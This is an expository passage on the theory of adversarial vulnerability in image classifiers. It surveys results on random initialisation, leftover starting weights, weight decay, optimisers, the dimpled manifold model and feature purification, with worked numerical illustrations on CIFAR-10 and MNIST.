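Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and output zero otherwise. In these networks, the derivative of an output with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any neuron on the path is inactive, meaning that it outputs zero. The usual starting weights for ReLU neurons have variance 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs. About half of the neurons are inactive for any given image, so each step along a path multiplies the mean square of the path's contribution by 1 divided by the number of inputs.

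With two hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ neurons, n₁ · n₂ paths connect a pixel to an output. The mean squared derivative is

n₁ · n₂ · (1/d) · (1/n₁) · (1/n₂) = 1/d.

The layer widths cancel, and each derivative has a typical size of 1/√d, as for the single neuron. The same holds for convolutional networks and any number of layers. The proof assumes that a neuron's activity doesn't depend on the weights, which is only approximately true. It also leaves out connections that skip layers, so it doesn't cover the ResNet-50 that Ilyas and colleagues used.

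Average pooling is an exception. An average-pooling layer replaces each small block of values with its average, so its weights are fixed and smaller than random ones. For 2 by 2 blocks, the theory predicts that each such layer halves the gradient. On CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were less vulnerable than similar networks without it, at nearly the same accuracy. The benefit was smaller than predicted because training raised the gradients of the networks with pooling to about ten times their initial level. The starting point therefore affects the trained network's vulnerability, but training can undo much of the benefit of starting with small gradients.

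### Theorems on random networks

A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, since the gradient could change direction before the attacker gets far enough. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) showed that this rarely happens in ReLU networks whose layers are each much narrower than the one before. For any fixed image x and nearly all random weights, an attacker who follows the gradient flips the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

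This result holds for any distribution of images, so it applies even to tasks that some other classifier could solve robustly. Some earlier theorems showed that every classifier must be fragile if the data are spread out in certain ways, whereas Daniely and Schacham trace the fragility to the network.

Random networks are sensitive because they are nearly linear over the distances that adversarial perturbations cover. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, describe the geometry for a network with one hidden layer. If we rescale the image to length √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, the output and the length of the gradient are both of order one. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so a single step along it, of constant length and tiny compared with the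 image, is enough to flip the sign of the output.

For ReLU neurons, the attacker could also step along the sum of the neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, without computing the gradient at each image. This direction is the same for every image, so one perturbation can work on many images as long as the network stays the same.

Later theorems relaxed the restrictions on width and design. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to networks with several layers, which need not get narrower. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. It needed to show only that the networks are nearly linear along the direction of the attack, not in every direction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial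 Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) obtained the same distance for convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

| Theorem | Random networks covered | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the one before |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU or smooth | Width less than exponential in d; with ReLU, also somewhat larger than d |
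| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; no layer exponentially wider than another |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, general neurons | Fixed depth; no upper limit on width |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth neurons (not ReLU) | Fixed depth; layers must not widen much |

Depth has to stay fixed because, as Bartlett and colleagues also prove, a sufficiently deep random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, so an attacker cannot flip its classification. They do not know how sensitivity declines between the fixed-depth case and this very deep one.

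The theorems describe what happens as networks become very large, and their conditions can be far from practical. In the proof by Bartlett and colleagues, the narrowest layer must be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest, and the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. For one hidden layer and 3,072 inputs, this requires more than 10²⁰⁰ neurons if we set an unspecified constant to 1. The proof therefore does not apply directly to a network for CIFAR-10.

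De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, attacked 200 random networks at each of several image sizes, using ten random images per network. The relative size of the smallest successful perturbation fell in proportion to 1/√d, which agreed well with theory for networks with about 100 inputs or more. They also proved that in very wide random networks, a perturbation that changes the class must, with high probability, have a length of at least about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

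### Enlarged images after training

Training changes the weights, so the assumptions behind all these results no longer hold. To test whether the square-root rule still holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at every size and attacked them with changes of at most 0.08% of the brightness range.

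After standard training, the sum of absolute gradient entries on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every image size.

Copying pixels adds no information to an image, so the extra vulnerability can't come from extra non-robust features in the data. For the single neuron, doubling the side length turns each pixel into four copies, each with its own random weight. The worst case stays at 1.39 if an attacker changes the four copies together, but rises to 2.77 if the attacker changes them separately. The increase comes entirely from differences between copies, which are off-data directions because the copies never differ in the training images. This is also a likely explanation for the trained networks, but it isn't established, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of perturbation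 separately.

Their result also concerns only the increase in vulnerability with image size, so it doesn't show how much of the vulnerability at the original 32 by 32 pixels has the same cause. A second experiment, on about 80,000 real photographs in twelve classes at up to 256 by 256 pixels, showed much the same trend. But larger photographs contain more detail, so the data may have contributed to the trend in that experiment.

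With mild adversarial training, vulnerability still grew with image size, but more slowly, and with stronger training the dependence eventually disappeared. Accuracy on unaltered images barely fell until the dependence was almost gone, so networks do not need most of this size-dependent sensitivity to classify well.

### Later training and the gap between training and test images

Some of a trained network's sensitivity arises during training. On the 256-by-256-pixel images, with little or no adversarial training, test loss reached its minimum after roughly 40 to 50 epochs (passes through the training set) and then rose steeply. The error rate on unaltered test images kept falling, but the error rate under attack rose. Networks stopped at the minimum test loss were slightly less accurate but much less vulnerable than networks trained to the end. Stopping early doesn't change a network's starting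 weights, so the later updates must have caused the difference.

After about 50 epochs, gradients shrank on the training images and no longer depended on image size, but on the test images they grew and remained proportional to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their initial gradient properties away from the training images.

A simpler explanation for part of this gap is that the gradient of the loss depends on the network's confidence as well as on how sensitive its scores are. By the paper's formula, the gradient approaches zero when the network assigns almost all probability to the correct class, as happens on training images late in training. The scores could be just as sensitive on those images as on test images. This explains the shrinking gradients more easily than the disappearance of the link with image size.

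The word "return" may also be misleading, because the measured gradients fit two other explanations. Training may never have removed the initial sensitivity in directions that the images do not cover, or the updates may have created new sensitivity that happens to follow the same square-root rule.

### Random and trained networks compared

De Palma and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones, which should be about equally fragile if the starting weights are the whole explanation. They trained a small network with skip connections to distinguish airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from the other five CIFAR-10 classes. For each image, they ran several attacks and recorded the smallest total change in pixel values that altered the network's prediction.

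Training on CIFAR-10 reduced this distance by a factor of about three on training images, test images and images of random pixels. In networks trained to separate odd from even digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the distance fell on random pixels but hardly changed on real digits.

The factor of three understates the CIFAR-10 result. The distance to a change of class is roughly the size of the output divided by the size of the gradient. Training usually makes outputs larger, because the loss rewards confident predictions, and larger outputs alone would increase the distance. If outputs grew here, gradients must have grown even more.

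De Palma and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with MNIST. First, photographs vary more than digits in background, size and viewpoint, which makes it harder for a network to keep them away from class boundaries. Second, their CIFAR-10 networks overfitted, with 98.8% accuracy on training images and 82.5% on test images, and may have relied on noise-like signals. This second explanation resembles the account of non-robust features, although a signal that fits only the training images would not be a useful feature.

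They also suspect that gradient descent makes networks less robust. Their guarantee for random networks also holds for networks trained by Bayesian inference, provided that the true labels come from the same kind of random network. Bayesian inference draws a network at random from those that fit the data. Gradient descent has no such guarantee, and other studies had found that it produces less robust classifiers. They did not test any of these explanations. Still, the starting procedure was the same for both datasets, so the different outcomes must depend on the data and on how training responds to them.

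### What initialisation can explain before training

Even without any pattern in the data, random weights explain why a network can react strongly to a change that is small in every pixel, and why a single gradient step is enough to find that change. But an untrained network classifies only about 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, by chance, so an attack on it mostly replaces one arbitrary label with another. For the starting weights to contribute to the fall in accuracy from 94.78% to 0.0%, their effect must last through training.

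Random weights alone also can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The worst perturbation for one random neuron moves the output of a second, independently drawn neuron by only about 0.03, no more than a perturbation with random signs would. Random weights contain no information about labels, so they also can't produce the 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with deterministic targets.

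The initialisation scale doesn't affect the robustness of an untrained network either. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every output by a common factor, which leaves each predicted class unchanged. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation of the same size as before. If larger starting weights make a trained network more fragile, they must change what gradient descent learns or how much of the random initialisation remains after training.

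## Starting weights that training leaves in place

In the example with a blank measurement, the random starting weight stayed at 0.6 because every correction to it was a multiple of zero. An image classifier can keep a large part of its starting weights in the same way. These weights have no effect on ordinary images, but an attacker can use them.

### Why some weights never change

As in a linear classifier, each update to a first-layer neuron adds multiples of training images to its weight vector w. After training, w is therefore the starting vector w₀ plus a combination of training images. The starting vector is itself the sum of a combination of training images and a part ŵ at right angles to all of them. Updates cannot change ŵ, so it keeps its random starting value. It also contributes zero to the neuron's sum on every training image.

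Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out how much sensitivity this part leaves behind. Their network has d inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, and its score is

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x).

The sign of the score gives the predicted class. Each entry of wᵢ starts as a normal random number with variance 1/d. The output weights uᵢ are set randomly to +1/√m or −1/√m and stay fixed, while gradient descent trains the wᵢ on the logistic loss. The images all lie in a flat subspace with d − ℓ dimensions, so ℓ is the number of off-data directions. The theorem assumes nothing else about the images, their number or their labels.

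Take any image in the subspace, and let k be the number of neurons active on it. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the off-data part of the score's gradient with respect to the image has length at least

√( kℓ / (2md) ).

The off-data gradient is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the k active neurons. We can treat the ŵᵢ as independent random vectors because they affect neither the training nor which neurons are active on an image in the subspace. Each entry of uᵢŵᵢ has variance 1/(md), so each entry of the sum has variance k/(md). Over ℓ directions, the squared length is about kℓ/(md), and the extra factor of 2 in the theorem allows for an unlucky draw.

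The bound depends on k/m, the fraction of neurons that are active, and ℓ/d, the fraction of input dimensions orthogonal to the subspace containing the data. Training longer or adding images from the same subspace doesn't lower the bound.

### One direction for many images

Melamed and colleagues also constructed an adversarial perturbation from these leftover weights. It points along

v = Σ sign(uᵢ) ŵᵢ

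or in the opposite direction. For an image with a positive score, the attacker moves against v. This lowers the sums of neurons with positive output weights and raises the sums of neurons with negative ones. For an image with a negative score, the attacker moves along v. Only the sign and length of the perturbation depend on the image. The fixed direction resembles the one Bubeck and colleagues found for untrained ReLU networks, but it uses only the part of the weights that training cannot reach.

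The construction works because each neuron responds mainly to its own contribution to v. That response is about ℓ/d, while the other neurons' contributions add random interference of about √(ℓm)/d. The interference stays small as long as there are far fewer neurons than off-data directions. The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which Melamed and colleagues describe as a technical limitation.

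With figures for CIFAR-10 (ℓ = 2,856 and d = 3,072, as explained below), this condition allows at most eight neurons. The guaranteed length is also of little practical use. The theorem promises a perturbation no longer than

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active neurons whose output weights oppose the current prediction. If these make up a quarter of the network and the score is 1, the limit is 47, more than three times the typical image length of 14. Much shorter perturbations may exist, but the theorem doesn't promise them for a network of this size.

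### The bound applied to CIFAR-10

Real images lie fairly close to a flat subspace, though not exactly in one. Melamed and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds and ranks the directions along which a dataset varies most. On CIFAR-10, the first 98 of 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance, and the first 216 account for 95%.

As an illustration, suppose the other 2,856 directions were completely empty. With half the neurons active, the bound is

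√( 0.5 × 2,856 / (2 × 3,072) ) = 0.48,

and the typical value, without the safety factor, is 0.68. A perturbation at the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5 would then move the score by about 0.34. That flips an image near the class boundary. But a network that is 99% confident has a score of 4.6, and changing its prediction would take a perturbation of length 7. So in this simple model, leftover weights alone do not reproduce the fall to 0.0% under attack. They could do more harm in a network that also trains its later layers, because growth in those layers can raise the score and the leftover sensitivity together.

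One reason the theorem doesn't strictly apply to CIFAR-10 is that the last 2,856 principal directions still contain five per cent of the variance. This corresponds to a component of length 3.1 in a typical image, six times the attack limit. Training therefore corrects the weights in these directions, but slowly. In a linear model with squared error, gradient descent corrects the weight along each principal direction at a rate proportional to the variance there, and the average variance is about 250 times smaller in these directions than in the first 216.

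The other reason is that most image classifiers are convolutional. A filter in the first layer typically reads a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, and slides across the whole image. Its updates are combinations of these patches, so training leaves a component of the filter unchanged only if no patch in any image contains the corresponding pattern. CIFAR-10 has about 50 million patches, and even a whole-image pattern that is almost absent from the data can be made up of common ones.

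### Convolutional filters and background noise

Weights can also stay near their starting values in directions where the data contain only noise. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a convolutional network with one hidden layer. In its model, each image consists of several patches. Some patches contain one of 2K patterns that identify the class, K for each of two classes, and the rest contain random noise at right angles to all the patterns.

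Gradient descent assigns each pattern to the filter that happens to start out most similar to it. That filter's component along the pattern then grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The patterns the network learns therefore depend on the data, and the random start only determines which filter learns each one.

In the noise directions, each filter starts with a random component of length about σ₀√d, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the starting weights and d is the input dimension. Training moves the filter in these directions by at most about σ₀√n, where n is the number of training images. The theorem requires d to be at least of order n⁴, so this movement is tiny compared with the starting length, and the random component barely changes. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this requirement, with 50,000 images and 3,072 dimensions.

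Zhang and colleagues also trained such networks on CIFAR-10 data and found that the rank of the filter matrix (roughly the number of independent directions its filters use) stayed close to that of the clean data as they added background noise. This is weak evidence about whether starting weights remain after training, because the inputs were ResNet-18 features instead of pixels and the starting weights had a standard deviation of at most one millionth. The rank calculation also excluded any component smaller than a hundredth of the largest, so it would have missed small remnants of the starting weights. "Robustly" in the paper's title refers to the background noise, and the experiments involved no adversarial attacks.

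### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If leftover starting weights cause part of the fragility, making them smaller should help. Melamed and colleagues proved that the off-data gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m) when the starting weights have standard deviation β. For CIFAR-10, setting β = 1/(d√2) makes the starting weights about 78 times smaller than usual and brings the bound below 1/√d, or 0.018.

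Weight decay achieves a similar reduction during training. It adds a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, where λ is a small constant, so each step also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The data can rebuild the weights that help to classify images, but nothing replenishes the off-data part. After T steps, it has shrunk by the factor

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ.

A typical CIFAR-10 schedule runs for 200 epochs with batches of 128 images, or 391 steps per epoch, and λ = 0.0005. The learning rate is 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. The first 39,100 steps shrink the leftover weights to 14% of their initial size. The remaining steps only reduce this to 13% because the learning rate is so low. Over the whole schedule, the illustrative bound falls from 0.48 to 0.06.

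Most practitioners also use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next ones. At the usual setting of 0.9, momentum makes the decay about ten times as fast, leaving only about a billionth of the leftover weights. Networks trained this way are still highly vulnerable, so weights in exactly empty directions are unlikely to be the main cause. The calculation applies less well to nearly empty directions, where faint variation in the images can keep rebuilding the weights.

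Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights and weight decay in small networks trained on 7 points along a line in two dimensions and on 25 points in a plane in three dimensions. Either change moved the class boundary farther from the data in the direction perpendicular to the line or plane. A five-layer network behaved similarly.

They then trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions, and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's starting weights by increasing factors and attacked 200 points after training. Smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to attacks in the empty directions and to unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on robustness to attacks within the data subspace. Initialisation scale therefore accounts for only part of the vulnerability, even when the data fit the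 theory perfectly.

The remedy is also harder to apply to common CIFAR-10 networks. Networks such as ResNet-50 use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sums to a fixed variance over the current batch, so multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant leaves the network's output essentially unchanged. Smaller starting weights can still matter, because each update then changes them by a larger proportion.

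Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, studied the question mainly in graph neural networks, which classify items from their links to other items. They derived an upper limit on how far an attack of size ε can move the output. For an ordinary network with several layers, the limit is ε times the product over layers of

2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W\*‖,

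where t is the number of training epochs, W₀ is the layer's starting weight matrix and W\* is the solution that training approaches. The limit grows with the starting weights, but it is extremely loose: 2ᵗ exceeds 10⁶⁰ after 200 epochs. A version with small learning rates grows more slowly. In either case, a rising upper limit doesn't show that actual vulnerability rises.

In Ennadir and colleagues' experiments on Cora and CiteSeer, two citation networks of scientific papers, larger variance in the starting weights made attacks more successful, by 5 to 15 percentage points when the attacker could change a number of links equal to 30% or 40% of the total. On MNIST, ordinary neural networks with four types of initialisation had similar accuracy on unaltered digits, but under an attack of size 0.1 the best and worst differed by about 60 points. The four types differ in more than scale, so this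 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

MNIST may be a poor guide to CIFAR-10, since De Palma and colleagues found that training affected robustness differently on the two datasets. A direct test on CIFAR-10 would be to train one convolutional design from several scales of starting weights, with and without weight decay, and measure robustness to attacks inside and outside the main data directions separately. Without that separation, it would be unclear whether a gain in robustness came from the starting weights or from a change in which patterns the network learns.

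### Lazy training

The starting weights matter most if training hardly moves any of them. In lazy training, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. Very wide networks with suitable scaling can train in this way. The trained network then computes approximately

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where f₀ is the function of the untrained network, and the numbers cᵢ come from training. K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how similar two inputs are from the network's point of view. Training only adds a correction, and the untrained function remains in the sum. In the first layer's part of the NTK, each term contains the product x·xᵢ, which an off-data perturbation cannot change. The correction therefore cannot cancel the slope of f₀ in those directions, except through changes in which neurons are active.

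Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, analysed a case with unlimited data, normally distributed inputs, a quadratic target function and neurons that each square their weighted input sum. They measured sensitivity by the average squared length of the gradient. According to their theorem, the untrained function leaves the error on new data unchanged but adds its full sensitivity to the trained network. They report that simulations with 450 inputs agreed, and that robustness fell clearly when the untrained function was large compared with the target.

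This result is hard to reconcile with the algebra of the model. The starting function is Σ zⱼ(wⱼ·x)², where zⱼ is the output weight of neuron j, and training can add any function 2Σ(wⱼ·x)(aⱼ·x). Choosing aⱼ = −zⱼwⱼ/2 cancels the starting function. The best-fitting function and its gradient are therefore the same with or without the starting function. If training failed to find that fit, the error on new data should rise as well.

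However, the starting weights can make a classifier more sensitive without increasing its error when the data do not vary in some directions, as in Melamed and colleagues' setting. The remaining starting function then cannot be detected from the classifier's outputs on test images.

Dohmatob and Bietti also considered full training, in which the weights can move far from their starting values. In that case, the network converges to the best approximation of the target that its size allows, whatever its starting weights. If it has at least as many neurons as input dimensions, it ends up exactly as sensitive as the target function. The inputs in their analysis vary in every direction, so there is no direction in which training would leave the starting weights unchanged.

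Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied how depth affects sensitivity in lazy training, comparing common initialisations for ReLU networks. LeCun initialisation gives each weight a variance of 1 divided by the neuron's number of inputs, and He initialisation doubles that. The paper's upper limit on sensitivity shrinks exponentially with depth under LeCun initialisation but grows polynomially under He initialisation and the scaling used in NTK theory. In a ten-layer network, the limit is 16 times lower with LeCun than with He initialisation.

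Zhu and colleagues measured the average change in the output over random perturbation directions, rather than the worst-case change. For a network with one output, this average is proportional to the length of the gradient at each image, so it still reflects the effect of a small Euclidean attack, although in 3,072 dimensions it is about 70 times smaller than that effect.

A more serious problem is that the measure tracks changes in the output, not in the predicted class. Smaller weights in every layer shrink both the output and its gradient. In an untrained ReLU network without bias terms, these effects cancel, so the perturbation needed to change the predicted class stays the same. The lower limit under LeCun initialisation therefore doesn't show that an attacker needs a larger perturbation.

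### Plain gradient descent and adaptive optimisers

Whether weights in nearly empty directions stay in place also depends on the update rule. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent with batches, moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. In a simplified form, called sign gradient descent, the rule is

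w ← w − η · sign(gradient),

so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount.

Suppose the blank measurement in the earlier example varies slightly and is 0.0001 in the first image instead of 0. Gradient descent with η = 1 changes the three weights by 0.124 (broad), 0.005 (faint) and 0.00005 (blank). Sign gradient descent with η = 0.01 changes each by 0.01, so even a direction in which the images hardly vary gets a full-sized update. If the variation in the blank measurement is unrelated to the label, the sign of its weight's update changes from batch to batch, and the weight wanders away from its starting value.

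Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared networks trained with SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven benchmark datasets, including CIFAR. Averaged over three random initialisations, accuracy on unaltered test images was similar for all three optimisers. The networks trained with SGD were the most accurate on every dataset under random noise, attacks limited by Euclidean distance and attacks limited by the change to each pixel. They chose the perturbation sizes separately for each dataset, so the comparison ranks the optimisers but doesn't mean that SGD makes a network robust at the standard perturbation limits.

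To explain the difference, they represented images as sums of cosine waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine pixel-to-pixel detail. The broad waves account for most of the variation in photographs. Removing certain frequencies from the training images barely affected accuracy, so they called these frequencies irrelevant. Networks trained with adaptive optimisers were much more sensitive to changes in these frequencies than networks trained with SGD. The loss doesn't determine how a network should use irrelevant frequencies, so their use depends on the optimiser.

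Ma and colleagues also analysed a linear model with three inputs. Gradient descent and sign gradient descent both reached an error close to zero, but sign gradient descent ended with larger weights. A Euclidean attack changes a linear model's output in proportion to the length of its weight vector, so the model with larger weights is more fragile. In deep networks, the corresponding measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Networks trained with SGD had smaller Lipschitz constants.

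However, "irrelevant" here means that a network does not need the frequency. The frequency may still predict the label if other frequencies supply the same information, as Hendrycks and Gilmer's results on fine detail suggest. The extra sensitivity under Adam could therefore come from real non-robust features as well as random weights.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an advantage for Adam that fits this possibility. In its experiments, small networks were trained on artificial data in which one class forms two clusters and the other forms one. Gradient descent relied on one input and separated the classes with a straight line, while Adam used both informative inputs and found a bent boundary closer to the best possible one. Adam also performed better than SGD on six benchmarks with misleading correlations, such as backgrounds that usually match the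 label.

These benchmarks, some of which consist of text, change which kinds of examples appear and don't use adversarial perturbations. The findings of Vasudeva and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Ma and colleagues. A network that uses more of the available patterns can cope better when one becomes misleading, but it can also give an attacker more faint patterns to alter.

### The dimpled manifold account

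In 2021, Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel proposed a geometric account, the dimpled manifold model. It starts from the common assumption that natural images lie close to a manifold, a thin and possibly curved sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. As Melamed and colleagues summarise it, the boundary between two classes lies very close to this sheet, so a very small step away from the sheet can cross the boundary. Shallow dimples are enough to take the boundary above the images of one class and below those of the other.

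This would explain why adversarial perturbations are so small and rarely look like the target class. The boundary is very close in the direction of the attack, while an image of another class may be far away along the sheet. Shamir and colleagues supported the account with experiments on artificial and natural images.

The theorem on two-layer networks covers the special case in which the sheet is flat. In that case, the off-data slope comes entirely from the starting weights. In the small experiments described above, smaller starting weights moved the boundary farther from the data. A boundary close to the data can therefore be left over from the random start rather than produced by training.

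Curved sheets pose a problem for this explanation. A direction that leaves the sheet at a picture of a dog may run along the sheet at a picture of a frog. Training on the frog then changes the network's weights in that direction, and the change can carry information about the label. A perturbation can therefore be off the sheet at one image and still contain a pattern that predicts a class. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case as an open problem.

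Ilyas and colleagues' results with relabelled images are another difficulty for any version of the account in which perturbations point only into empty space, because a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary photographs from directions that are empty for all images. The account can accommodate these results if perturbations mix off-manifold components with patterns from other images, but it then has to include non-robust features. Attacks within the data subspace also succeeded in Melamed and colleagues' experiments, and a boundary that stays close to the sheet doesn't explain their success.

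### Bugs inside useful features

Sensitivity left over from initialisation is a bug in the strict sense, since it comes from one network's random starting weights. In the CIFAR-10 illustration, a perturbation of length 0.5 along one network's off-data gradient changes that network's score by about 0.34 but changes the score of a separately initialised network by only about 0.006.

Yet, as with Goh's blend, the formal definition can count a neuron with such weights as a non-robust feature. Take a linear neuron whose learned weights have length 0.5, with an output that has a standard deviation of 0.5 over the data and a usefulness of 0.8. Under a Euclidean attack of size 0.5, Goh's formula gives a robust usefulness of

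0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.3.

Adding leftover weights of length 0.96, the typical value with 2,856 empty directions, does not change the neuron's output on any image in the data, but it increases the length of the total weight vector to 1.09. The neuron's robust usefulness falls to −0.29, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature. The weight decay schedule without momentum would shrink the leftover part to 0.12 and bring robust usefulness back up to 0.29, without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

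In directions where the training images barely vary, the weights may combine what remains of their random starting values with a faint pattern that gradient descent has learned from the images, and the two can't be cleanly separated. Weight decay shrinks both, but only the learned pattern can help another network recognise classes such as frogs.

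## How gradient descent adds fragile components to learned features

Leftover starting weights do the most harm in directions where the training images barely vary. Gradient descent can also make a neuron fragile in directions where the images do vary, and this fragile part carries information about the label. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved that this happens in a simplified model of images. A typical neuron in their model learns one robust feature, but gradient descent also adds a small amount of all the other features (a "dense mixture").

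### Images built from a few features

The model, known as sparse coding, builds each image x as

x = Mz + ξ.

The columns of M are d features, M₁ to M_d, which are vectors of length 1 in pixel space, all at right angles to one another. The entries of z give the amount of each feature in the image, and ξ is random noise. Only about k of the d features are present in each image, where k is smaller than √d. The entry of z for a feature that is present is typically about ±1/√k, so the image without its noise has a length of about 1.

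The label depends on all the features that are present:

y = sign(q₁z₁ + … + q_d z_d).

The numbers q₁ to q_d have similar sizes, and we can take each to be +1 or −1. Every feature then provides a little evidence for one of the two classes.

A linear classifier could add up this evidence by using the sum of all the features, Mq = q₁M₁ + … + q_dM_d, as its weight vector. Without noise, it would classify every image correctly. But an attacker could flip most predictions with a perturbation of length about 1/√d that shifts all d features slightly in the harmful direction.

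A better classifier ignores any feature with a coefficient smaller than about half of 1/√k. Small shifts in absent features then have no effect, and an attacker needs a perturbation of length about 1/√k. With d = 10,000 and k = 27, that length is 0.19, compared with 0.01 for the less robust classifier. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can represent the better classifier, because subtracting a constant (a bias) from each neuron's sum sets weak responses to zero. According to the theorem, standard training doesn't produce this classifier.

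### How neurons acquire their features

Allen-Zhu and Li's network has slightly more neurons than there are features and starts from small random weights. By chance, each neuron's weights are a little more similar to some features than to others. These differences grow during the first phase of training, while accuracy stays near 50%. If one feature starts with a clear enough lead in a neuron, its share of the neuron's weights grows faster than the others' shares until it dominates.

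The leading feature in a neuron needs only a tiny lead. At d = 10,000, the proof requires it to start at 4.31 standard deviations and every other feature to start below 4.30. With enough neurons, there is a high probability that each feature starts with this lead in at least one neuron and stays ahead there for the rest of training. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to winning a lottery ticket, and illustrate it on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

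As in Zhang and colleagues' model of convolutional filters, chance decides only which neuron learns which feature.

### How updates add a dense mixture

In the second phase, the loss falls and the network becomes accurate. A neuron that has won feature j is now active mainly on images that contain this feature. As in a linear classifier, each update adds those images, each multiplied by its label and a positive factor ℓ′, to the neuron's weights.

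These images also contain other features. To see their effect, we can measure how far an average update moves the neuron along Mq, the direction that combines all the features. The movement is approximately proportional to

E[ y · (q₁z₁ + … + q_d z_d) · ℓ′ · active ],

where "active" is 1 if the neuron responds to the image and 0 otherwise. Since y is the sign of the sum in brackets, their product is never negative. The other two factors can't be negative either. Every image that activates the neuron therefore pushes it towards Mq.

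A rough count gives the size of the effect. Feature j and any other feature have about the same average correlation with the label. The neuron picks up nearly all of the correlation for feature j, because it is active whenever that feature is present. It picks up the correlation for another feature only on the fraction k/d of images that activate it. Each of the other features therefore grows about k/d times as fast as feature j, and after training the neuron's weights are approximately

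α · ( Mⱼ + (k/d) · Σ qᵢMᵢ ),

where α is a scale factor and the sum runs over all features except j. The second term is the dense mixture. The theorem confirms its average size up to a small power of d.

*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses the same formula but describes k as the number of image classes. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, k is the number of features present in an image, and there are only two classes.

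Fragile components build up in learned features because gradient descent moves the weights along any direction that correlates with the label at their current values, whether or not the finished classifier will need that direction. Gradient descent can also combine features in larger proportions, a bias that *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses.

### A small response that adds up

Allen-Zhu and Li state their main theorem for k = d^0.36. For d = 10,000, this gives k ≈ 27.5, so each of the other features has a weight of k/d = 0.00275 in the neuron. The mixture of these features has a length of 0.275, compared with 1 for the neuron's own feature.

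A clean image contains about 27 features with coefficients of about ±0.19. Their contributions to the mixture's response partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.003, which is less than 2% of the neuron's response to its own feature.

Now suppose an attacker adds a perturbation of length 0.2 along the mixture. Each of the 10,000 features changes by only 0.002, about a hundredth of the coefficient of a feature that is present. But all the changes have the harmful sign, so the mixture's response is

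10,000 × 0.00275 × 0.002 = 0.055,

which is 20 times its response to the clean image.

A shift of 0.055 in one neuron would do little damage, but the network's score is a sum over neurons. If a different neuron has learned each feature, about 27 neurons are active on the image, and their mixtures point in nearly the same direction. Together they shift the score by 27.5 × 0.055, or about 1.5. The score typically has a size of 1 or less, so this shift changes most predictions. If the neurons had learned only pure features, the same perturbation would shift the score by less than 0.06.

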